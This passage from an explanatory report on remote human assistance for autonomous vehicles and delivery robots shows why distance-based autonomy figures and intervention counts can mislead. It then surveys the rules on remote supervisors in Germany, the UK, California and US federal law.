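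| Type of help | Distance without a human driver | Requests | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long drive | 99.2% | 1 | 95 seconds |
| Sixteen short drives | 99.2% | 16 | 320 seconds |
| Forty approvals | 100% | 40 | 200 seconds |

The first two robots drive the same share of their distance autonomously, but the second takes more than three times as much of its operator's time. The third scores perfectly by distance even though it interrupts someone every 250 meters. A robot covers no distance while it waits for approval, so this measure can completely miss a robot's reliance on approval.

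The share of distance that humans drive also does little to explain how many robots one person can handle. If a human drives 0.8% of the distance at the robots' usual speed, driving for 20 robots takes only about 16% of one operator's time. The limit could come from switching between robots, answering questions, or handling requests that arrive at the same time. Moving from two or three robots per operator to 20 may also mean that operators stopped watching each robot and began waiting for requests. That would save a lot of labor even if the robots hadn't improved.

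A fall in interventions can be misleading too. Suppose a fleet has 30 interventions a day, 10 lasting ten seconds each and 20 lasting two minutes each. If better software removed all the short ones, the company could truthfully report one third fewer interventions, but the operators would spend only 4% less time on them. The number of interventions would also fall if the robots made fewer deliveries.

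To make such claims comparable, a company would need to report requests per kilometer and per delivery, the time people spend on each request, how long the robots wait, and whether approvals count as interventions. Readers can calculate an upper limit on human time per ride from Waymo's figures for rides and staff, but not from a share of distance alone.

### What the law requires of remote helpers

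Germany has written a form of approval-gated operation into law. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a maneuver it proposes. If an instruction from the supervisor would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself in a minimal risk condition. The law thus requires vehicles to be able to reject advice, an ability that American companies describe as a feature of their own designs. The Austin incident suggests that such a rule works best for dangers the vehicle can detect.

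The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no "user in charge", meaning that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. A licensed company, called the operator, must deal with problems on these journeys. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for operators to regulations.

California regulates remote staff through the permits that companies need to run driverless vehicles. Zoox says it trains its staff according to the state's rules, and Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. The state tightened its rules in 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced new standards for remote operations staff, broader data reporting and more enforcement tools. A California State Assembly hearing paper calls the changes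 the most significant since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

The US had no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026, according to Markey's office. Companies could therefore set their own rules for signal delay, staff qualifications and the number of vehicles per assistant. Federal regulators still have some influence through crash reports, recalls and exemptions. Zoox, for example, operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and includes training and reporting requirements that apply only to Zoox.
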